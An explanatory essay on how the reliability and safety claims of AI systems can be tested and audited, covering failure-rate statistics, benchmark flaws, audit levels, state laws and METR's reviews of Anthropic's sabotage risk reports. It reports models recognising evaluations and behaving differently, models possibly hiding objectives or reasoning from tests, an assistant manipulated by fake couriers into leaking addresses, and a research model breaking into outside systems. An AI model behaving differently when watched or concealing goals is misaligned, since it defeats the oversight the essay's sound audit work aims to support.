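The lower the claimed failure rate, the more trials are needed to support it, in proportion. Supporting a claim that fewer than 1 in a million conversations fail takes about 3 million conversations without a failure, and a claim of fewer than 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. Engineers who build software for aircraft ran into this problem decades ago, because civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

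They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after watching a program run without failure for a time t₀. Under their assumptions, the probability that it survives a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Testers would have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before the program had a 50% chance of lasting a billion more.

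Testing many copies of a system at once still takes too long to show that failures are extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They also checked whether engineers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program, the fitted trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would alone take about 340,000 years to appear.

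Evidence from outside the test can raise confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it adds less than people hope. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%. A developer's good record can give the retailer some confidence, but far too little to support a one-in-a-billion claim.

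Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft because a conversation takes seconds and a developer can run thousands of identical copies at once, so testing 3 million conversations may be practical. About 20 years after the original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheap computing had made much larger tests feasible, and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

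As tests get larger, though, more of the remaining doubt concerns the equipment that runs and grades them. If the leak detector catches only 80% of leaks, the developer needs 3,744 conversations without a flag instead of 2,995. When leaks are rare, false alarms matter even more than missed leaks. *The First Positive* describes a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test gives one false alarm for every 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. Similarly, if an assistant leaks in 1 of 10,000 conversations and the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, about ten out of eleven flags will be false. Unless staff reread every flagged conversation, the developer will greatly overestimate the leak rate.

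### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The figure of 2,995 depends on three assumptions: the test conversations are independent, they come from the same population as real ones, and the assistant behaves the same way in both. In the assurance case for the privacy claim, separate sub-claims had to justify some of these assumptions. Each can easily be wrong, and running more conversations of the same kind won't correct a wrong assumption.

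A program's reliability varies from place to place because users give it different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. For example, the retailer's assistant might leak in 1 of 5,000 ordinary requests but in 1 of 20 requests from users pretending to be couriers. If 2% of real requests come from such users, the overall rate is about 1 in 840. From a test without such requests, the developer would estimate 1 in 5,000, however many conversations the test included.

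Developers often enlarge a test by running each request many times or changing a few words. If the assistant always responds to a given request the same way, running 100 requests 30 times each reveals no more than running each once. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3 in 100 on the failure rate, even though the log contains 3,000 conversations.

Real models fall between this extreme and full independence. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 easy questions, six times each. The questions come in families of four close variants. In one family, 15 of the models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. A tester who left out the difficult variant would have concluded that nearly all the models could do the task.

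A fixed list of requests can't represent a person who changes tactics after each refusal. To check whether other models had memorised the answers to a programming test, OpenAI used a model to imitate such a person. The questioning model had 15 turns per task and could adjust its approach after each one. A leak test could work the same way. Persistence helps an attacker even without new tactics. If each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 5% chance of getting an address.

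The version of an AI system that was tested may differ from the version in use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, a changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) recorded that the company had changed how some of the model's safeguards behaved, so the system first described differed slightly from the one in use. Settings can matter as much as updates. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 92% of questions correctly on a single try when it used the most reasoning and 79% when it used little. A developer that tests the model at the high setting and deploys it at the low one has not tested the system as deployed.

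Fixing a fault also creates a new version. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that running the program again for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair. If the developer blocks the courier trick after 2,900 clean conversations and one leak, it can't complete the test by running only another 95, because the earlier conversations tested the old version.

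**Models that recognise tests.** A language model may notice that a conversation is a test and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance, and that newer models from the same company generally did better. They measured whether models can do this when asked, not whether models do it unprompted and act on it.

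Recognising a test affects models' behaviour to different degrees and in different directions, according to the review of earlier experiments in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested much more often than earlier models had, but with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Such remarks are an unreliable guide to whether a model has recognised a test. They were extremely rare in the tests in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

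Some evaluators have already withheld results or assessments for this reason. According to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model. The retailer's assistant might guard addresses more carefully when it suspects a test. A model could also be more careless in a test if it works out that nobody real will be harmed. In either case, a larger test would give a more precise estimate of the assistant's failure rate in tests, which differs from its rate in real use.

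One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a method in which OpenAI researchers remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the new model write its own. The developer could do this with logs from the retailer's previous assistant, replacing the personal details. However, the earlier replies would still come from a different model. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model affected judgements of whether a conversation was real, even after several turns were replaced.

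### Whether the test measures what the requirement means

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The retailer's contract is about other customers' personal data, so a detector that also flags customers' own addresses measures something else. The developer could run a million conversations with that detector and get a very precise result that still doesn't measure whether the system meets the contract.

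SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, shows how hard it is to design tests that establish whether a requirement is met. In each task, a model is given a description of a real software problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed every task to remove unfair ones. Developers used it widely to report progress until OpenAI abandoned it.

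OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons for the claim in its title, the first being that many of the benchmark's hidden tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its older models had not consistently solved, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Because OpenAI audited only tasks the model struggled with, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the flawed tasks make up at least 16% of all 500, which is a lot when the best models score around 80%.

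The second reason is that models had seen some of the answers. The tasks come from public software projects, which AI developers also use as training data. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. A high score might therefore partly reflect memory, while the flawed tests pulled scores down. The two errors don't cancel out, because their sizes differ between models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

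OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. This time the reviewers also found many tests that were so weak that incomplete fixes passed. Engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's automated reviewers put the figure at 4.1%. For a safety or privacy requirement, a weak test is usually more dangerous than an overly strict one, which mostly wastes the developer's time. OpenAI had every reason to choose well and still picked two flawed benchmarks in a row, which suggests that customers shouldn't assume a benchmark is valid.

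### Being right once and being right every time

Even a valid set of questions can yield different scores depending on how answers are counted. Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks show what models can do at their best and hide how often they fail at simple things. They therefore counted a model as reliable on a family of questions only if it answered all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but were reliable on an average of 86% of families.

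| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors were independent and equally likely everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |

The last column, which isn't from the paper, raises the first score to the power of 16. The models did much better than those figures because their errors cluster in a few difficult questions. This clustering helps users whose questions are all easy for the model but hurts anyone who keeps asking a hard one. About 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects that partly hide each other.

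The requirement determines which score is relevant. The retailer's ceiling is an average over conversations, so the rate on a single try is the right measure. If the contract instead said that customers must get the correct refund amount however they phrase the question, consistency would matter, and the first column would be misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 percentage points on a single try but by 29 on consistency. Refusals account for some of that gap, because Kelly and colleagues count them as failures when the questions are harmless, as they are here. A test of privacy might reasonably count a refusal as a success.

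These percentages don't describe everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. This makes the exam harder for models than a random sample of simple questions would be. People answered only 91% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three out of four people got right. Nobody measured how consistently people answered the variants.

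### Refuting a claim and watching it after release

Testing is a quick way to find out that a claim is false. Suppose a developer claims that an assistant leaks in at most 1 of 1,000 conversations. If it really leaks in 1 of 100, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak within 300 conversations. Five leaks in the first 1,000 would be strong evidence against the claim, because an assistant that leaks in exactly 1 of 1,000 would have only a 0.4% chance of leaking that often. A bad enough assistant can fail on the first afternoon of testing, while supporting the claim with 95% confidence takes at least 2,995 conversations.

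Refutation also depends less on the assumptions. A single leak refutes the claim that the assistant never leaks, however bizarre the request. A claim about a rate is harder to refute this way. If the assistant gives in to 1 in 20 fake couriers, fake couriers would have to make up about 2% of real requests to push the leak rate to the ceiling on their own. The developer has still learned about a fault it can fix, and a customer has a specific question to ask.

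Monitoring after release removes several of the problems because it covers real users, their changing tactics and the version in use. With 50,000 relevant conversations a month, the assistant handles 2,995 in less than two days. Monitoring can also show whether the leak rate is rising, which no test before release can do. Incidents can also change a developer's wider assessments. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

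Leaks still have to be detected before they can be counted. Complaints are a poor way to count them, since a person who has tricked the assistant into revealing a stranger's address won't report it, and the stranger may never find out. Staff could reread a random sample of conversations, but the sample has to be large to catch rare leaks. An automatic detector can check every conversation, but it has the false alarms and missed leaks already described.

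Monitoring also exposes real customers to any failures the tests missed. The developer can reduce this harm by releasing each version gradually. If only 10% of shoppers get the new assistant at first, collecting 2,995 relevant conversations takes about 18 days. In that time, an assistant that leaks in 1 of every 700 such conversations would leak about four times, compared with about 43 times if every shopper had it.

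## What developers claim and what it takes to check each claim

Developers publish test results and many other statements about their systems. A system card, published with a new model, describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report explains how dangerous the developer thinks its models are, and a safety policy sets out what the developer will do as they become more capable. An auditor could check some of the statements in these documents in a day, but no amount of work would settle others.

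### Five kinds of claim

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. This claim is a measured result. Developers also make other kinds of claims when they describe safeguards, state that they follow procedures, judge risks to be low or make promises.

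| Kind of claim | Example from 2026 | Evidence that would verify it | Can an auditor judge its accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development work | Task records, the rules for classifying them, and a second classification of a random sample | Yes, if the rules are clear |
| Description of a safeguard | OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order | Unannounced halt orders on randomly chosen jobs | Yes |
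| Statement about a procedure | OpenAI reviews a model before staff may use it | Dated approvals, compared with logs of who used the model and when | Yes |
| Judgement that risk is low | Anthropic rates the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm as "low" | The facts behind the rating, the reasoning and any evidence the developer left out | Only the accuracy of the facts; the judgement itself can be reasonable or unreasonable |
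| Promise | Six companies will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | A signed contract | Not before the deadline |

On the scale Anthropic used, Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves it. An auditor could estimate the share of tasks Claude led to within about four percentage points by reclassifying a random sample of 400. But if people often disagree about whether Claude led a task or only helped with it, the 26% figure is too loosely defined to verify.

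To check the 35-second claim, the auditor could issue halt orders itself on randomly chosen jobs. If 59 orders all took effect within 35 seconds, the auditor could be 95% confident that at least 95% of such orders would. OpenAI's statement that two independent layers keep its models off the internet is harder to check, because the auditor would have to find out whether one stolen password or one faulty update could disable both.

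Dates are good evidence of whether a company followed its procedures. If staff started using a model on Monday and the reviewers approved it on Thursday, the company broke its own rule that approval comes first. An auditor can't tell from the dates whether the reviewers read the evidence, so the auditor would also have to interview them.

An auditor cannot check a risk rating of "low" against a measurement. Even a decade without a catastrophe would not rule out a risk that was far too high. The auditor can still check whether the company's facts are right, whether it applied its own definition of "low" and whether it ignored contrary evidence. The auditor may also agree with the rating, but that agreement is a second opinion. METR, an independent evaluator, has given such opinions on Anthropic's risk reports.

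When a company promises to do something by a deadline, an auditor can check whether it kept the promise only once the deadline arrives. Before then, the auditor can check only whether the company is preparing to keep it. A promise to "take safety seriously" can never be checked, because it has no deadline and no defined result.

A single sentence can contain several kinds of claim. A developer might write that it tested a model thoroughly, found no dangerous abilities and therefore considers the risk low. An auditor may be able to verify the test results but not the conclusion.

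### Claims that something is absent

Some claims are either true or false but very hard to verify. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguishes claims by the evidence they need. Tests of a model's behaviour can show that it has some ability or that its bias is within certain limits, but they cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective during testing produces the same record as a model that has none.

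If the model hid its objective perfectly, a clean test record would be equally likely whether the claim was true or false, so it would score 0 on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure. A model that sometimes revealed its objective would be less likely to produce a long clean record, so such a record would be some evidence for the claim, though nobody knows how much.

Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't justify the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. To make such claims less fragile, they want outsiders to examine models' internal activity as well as their answers. They cite experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

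That result is impressive, but most flags would be false if deceptive responses were rare, as with rare leaks. The experimenters also had access to the models' internals, which independent verifiers usually lack. The position paper acknowledges that methods for interpreting models are not yet mature enough to settle these claims.

### Verifying claims and evaluating systems

The most ambitious plan for checking developers' claims is *Frontier AI Auditing*, written by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, and many co-authors. It came out in January 2026 with the launch of Brundage's nonprofit institute, AVERI. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute aims to "envision, enable, and incentivize" audits, not mainly to carry them out.

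The proposal distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing a system or company, whether or not the company has claimed anything about it. Verification therefore resembles an attestation engagement, while evaluation resembles a direct engagement.

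Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to verify a developer's claims and also to evaluate the company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. If auditors only verified claims, a developer could avoid scrutiny by claiming very little. The proposal covers four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

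It acknowledges that nobody has yet agreed on criteria detailed enough for such audits. This gap is serious because, under ISAE 3000, an auditor without suitable criteria should turn down the work.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The depth of the audits would vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and the cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Methods | What it could still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
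|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests, some attempts to defeat the safeguards, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the developer's tests; extensive attacks on safeguards; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
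| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Continuous automated monitoring; study of models' internal workings; review of major decisions as they happen | Deception that also compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, tamper-evident logs, and physical sites at short notice | Several independent audit teams, hardware inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

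The proposal recommends that every frontier developer undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that those with the most advanced systems soon move up to AAL-2. The dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments starting soon. In January 2026, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

For the retailer's assistant, an AAL-1 auditor could run its own leak test through the same interface that customers' software uses. An AAL-2 auditor could also rerun part of the developer's test, read the log and confirm that the tested version was the one on the website. An AAL-3 auditor would know if the developer secretly kept a second assistant that leaks more for another customer. An AAL-4 audit would be far too expensive for a claim about postal addresses. It would be used to check something like an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to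 cheat.

### How the levels compare with accountants' assurance

The lowest level takes its name from accountancy, and its sample conclusion, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks," has the same negative form as accountants' limited assurance. But auditors at this level largely accept the company's statements without checking them. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that such work would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

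The two scales don't otherwise correspond. Limited and reasonable assurance describe how much risk of error remains in a conclusion on any subject. An AAL also depends on how much of the company the auditor examines and how determined a deception the audit could withstand. In three weeks, an auditor might gather enough evidence for reasonable assurance that a test log contains 10 leaks, but the engagement would still be AAL-1 because it was short and covered one system.

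AAL-2 resembles reasonable assurance in that auditors draw conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. But AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, while accountants giving reasonable assurance must also consider deliberate misstatements. AAL-3 is probably the closest match, though it covers a whole company. AAL-4 has no counterpart in accountancy and is modelled on the verification of arms control treaties.

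Two of the AALs are called "moderate" and "high", labels that the IAASB rejected for its own levels. The AAL definitions are fairly specific about an auditor's time, access and methods, but they don't include the share of false claims that an audit at each level would catch. Until somebody measures that, a customer can't work out how much an AAL-2 conclusion should raise their confidence.

### When a correct finding misleads

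An auditor can be right about one system and still give a false impression of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it can happen.

One problem is "portfolio blindness", in which an audit misses faults in models it did not examine. A developer has many models besides its best-known product, including research models and special versions for particular customers. If it runs 20 systems and one leaks badly, an auditor who examines four at random has an 80% chance of missing it, and the chance is higher if the developer offers its best-behaved systems for inspection. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July was a research model, so an audit limited to public products would not have covered it.

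"Configuration drift" happens when the model stays the same but something around it changes. If the developer gives the retailer's assistant a new search tool or relaxes a filter, last month's leak rate may no longer apply.

Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. An assistant might refuse to reveal a full address but give the street in one conversation and the house number in another. Testers who judged each conversation separately would find no leak. Conversely, strict database permissions can make a leaky model harmless.

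The fourth error concerns security. A company that protects its public service well may still protect its research computers badly. If thieves copy the model, they can run it without the safeguards the auditor tested. At least two leading AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

To avoid these errors, auditors would look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They would include hardware because a lot of unexplained computing time could be a sign of an undisclosed model. The proposal recommends examining the company as a whole even when an audit focuses on one system, and stating in the report what the auditor had to assume about everything else.

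However, a company-wide conclusion has a drawback for customers such as the retailer, which mainly wants to know about one assistant. That assistant could be weak even if the opinion of the whole company is favourable. A favourable opinion of one product can likewise hide weaknesses in the company.

### What auditors need to see

Most outside evaluators have had only "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model requests and read its answers. With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With "white-box" access, they can inspect all of its internals and modify it. Evaluators also need a version of the model without safeguards to find out how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed.

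To check claims about procedures or safeguards, auditors need incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and permission to question staff, as well as access to the model. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets basic conditions for independence, access and transparency. Bodkin and colleagues note that it covers access to systems, data and documents, but not to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

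Developers have legitimate reasons to be careful, since someone could steal a model from an auditor's laptop. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as buyers' advisers do before a merger. Tests could also run inside secure hardware that hides the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in use.

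Under the proposal, auditors should draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without justification. Kim and colleagues have a stricter rule in their assurance scheme, which rates systems from 1 to 4. A system gets a 1 if the assessors had inadequate access to any stage of its life, and a 2 if they had access and found it below basic industry expectations. A developer therefore can't improve its rating by hiding a failure. ISAE 3000 is more lenient, because an auditor who lacks evidence would qualify the conclusion or decline to give one.

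### When audit conclusions should expire

Even if an auditor has full access, their conclusion about a frontier system may become misleading within days or weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that each conclusion specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse or be downgraded when one of them changes.

Different parts of a company would need checking at different intervals. Auditors might examine its governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they arise, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time.

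The retailer's assistant changes every six weeks, so the length of an audit could be a serious problem. A three-week AAL-1 audit that began on release day would be useful for only three weeks before the next change. A six-month AAL-2 audit would span about four model changes, so its findings about the first version would be out of date long before the audit ended. Findings about the release procedure would last longer. Slow, deep audits may therefore suit claims about how a company works, while claims about a model's behaviour need tests that the auditor can repeat automatically.

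Expiry also requires a rule about which changes cancel the conclusion. The conclusion would almost never be valid if correcting a spelling mistake in the assistant's instructions cancelled it, but if only a new model did, the developer could widen the database permissions and keep its clean opinion. According to the proposal, experts have not agreed on which changes should count.

### What developers propose

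The companies that would undergo these audits have a more modest scheme. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how outside assessors can confirm the developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. A customer who reads that outsiders "assessed" a model needs to know which of these they did, because somebody who helped design the developer's tests has not checked those tests independently.

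Confirmation comes closest to an audit of claims, and takes three forms.

In replication testing, assessors rerun important tests, especially those with results close to a danger threshold. They might find a scoring error, or that a small change in wording alters the result. But replication is expensive, and models don't always behave the same way twice. If the assistant's true leak rate is 1 in 2,000, about 98% of repeated tests of 20,000 conversations would find between 4 and 17 leaks, so a second test that found 15 would not contradict the developer's count of 10.

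In a methodology review, assessors ask whether a test measures the right thing. Questions about dangerous microbes may measure general knowledge of biology rather than the ability to make a weapon. A reviewer of the leak test might notice that all the conversations were in English. But reviewers who don't run the test can't tell if the software recorded the results wrongly.

In a holistic review, assessors examine the whole argument, from the evidence to the decision to release. They look for unstated assumptions, circular reasoning and places where a lack of evidence of danger is treated as evidence of safety. The forum acknowledges that these reviews depend heavily on the reviewer, and that documents describe how safeguards should work rather than how they perform.

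These three checks fit well with an assurance case because they address the evidence, its relevance and the argument. Their weakness is that developers control them. Developers decide when and how deeply it is most useful to engage assessors, and should give them "only the minimum information necessary". Confirmation takes place within the developer's own framework, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own measures and widen their inquiry if they find something worrying. The forum also does not ask its members to publish the results, so a company that followed all of its report could still keep an embarrassing finding to itself. The report excludes wider auditing practices from its scope, so it would be unfair to judge it as a plan for audits.

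Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test models and would presumably get more business if audits became common. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, where two of the co-authors work, as well as employees of leading AI companies. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence that audits are worth their cost, though they don't make the argument wrong.

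Bodkin and colleagues raise the separate objection that no existing proposal tests whether a developer's staff understand what they are building. AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An AAL-2 auditor would interview staff about how the company works, but if those staff rely on an AI system to explain their own project, their answers are weaker evidence than they appear.

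Their remedy is a "comprehension audit", which resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and the team responsible has to explain its design, its behaviour and how they produced it, without help from AI. The team doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because no one in the field knows. If the team fails, work that depends on the research stops until they can explain it. Engineers who understand a system can still build it badly, so a comprehension audit would supplement, not replace, an audit of the system.

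### Laws about what developers claim

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. It also prohibits large developers from misstating whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

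The prohibition doesn't apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly and with good reason rated a risk as low would not be liable merely because the rating turned out to be wrong. The legal test for judgements is therefore whether they were reasonable, much like the test an auditor has to apply.

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to involve any. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required third-party safety assessments of developers. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them. They exaggerate slightly, because they list civil penalties among the things dropped, and SB 53 kept those. But a false statement could still go unnoticed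 until an employee reported it or something went wrong.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also prohibits materially false or misleading statements. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, both state laws fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, but neither covers social harms such as emotional dependence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the first three fully and social harms partly.

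The EU code is voluntary, but it goes further on outside testing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that signatories whose models could pose systemic risks must give external evaluators free access to test them. These signatories must also normally have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless it is at least as safe as a similar model or they can't find qualified evaluators. This is evaluation in Brundage's sense, because the evaluators test the model but nobody has to verify what the developer says about it in its system card.

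Bills before the US Congress would create a federal regulator with evaluations of its own, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### The White House accord

The main federal commitment to audits is voluntary for now. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force.

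By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up a team of its own and engage an outside auditor to "monitor model safety", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, each is to announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls, including controls to stop models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

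The published commitments don't specify criteria for the auditors to apply, a level of assurance or a duty to publish the results. They also don't set a deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to accept the work without knowing what to check the company against. The companies could then write standards they already meet. The word "monitor" is ambiguous, because an auditor could watch a company's models for years without giving a conclusion about its claims.

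It will be easy to check in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But a three-week review of one model, with results that only the board sees, would satisfy the commitment just as well as a multiyear AAL-3 engagement.

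## What happened when outsiders reviewed developers' risk reports

Some frontier developers have let outsiders examine their claims about risk. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, along with assessments of its own. It usually explained what it had checked, what it had accepted without checking and what the company was allowed to delete.

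### The first review, in October 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They describe the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy.

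According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind a previous ruling on the model's autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, but could not publish the answers. The assumptions included that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal its abilities and had not held back any essential information.

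To test those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning during training may stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's question prompted the revision, but METR depended on Anthropic to find the problem and report it.

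Anthropic's redactions were small and covered its training-data filtering, training methods, differences between models and progress in internal research. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions, confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, and agreed that the cuts protected commercial secrets or prevented misuse. The only redacted facts that mattered to METR's assessment were the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 and an estimate of the increase in effective computing power between an earlier model and Opus 4. Readers can't see that estimate, and METR could not directly verify it.

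Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, but changed nothing. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might have simple misaligned habits it could follow without writing any reasoning about them. The final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime.

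METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and that its own review practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

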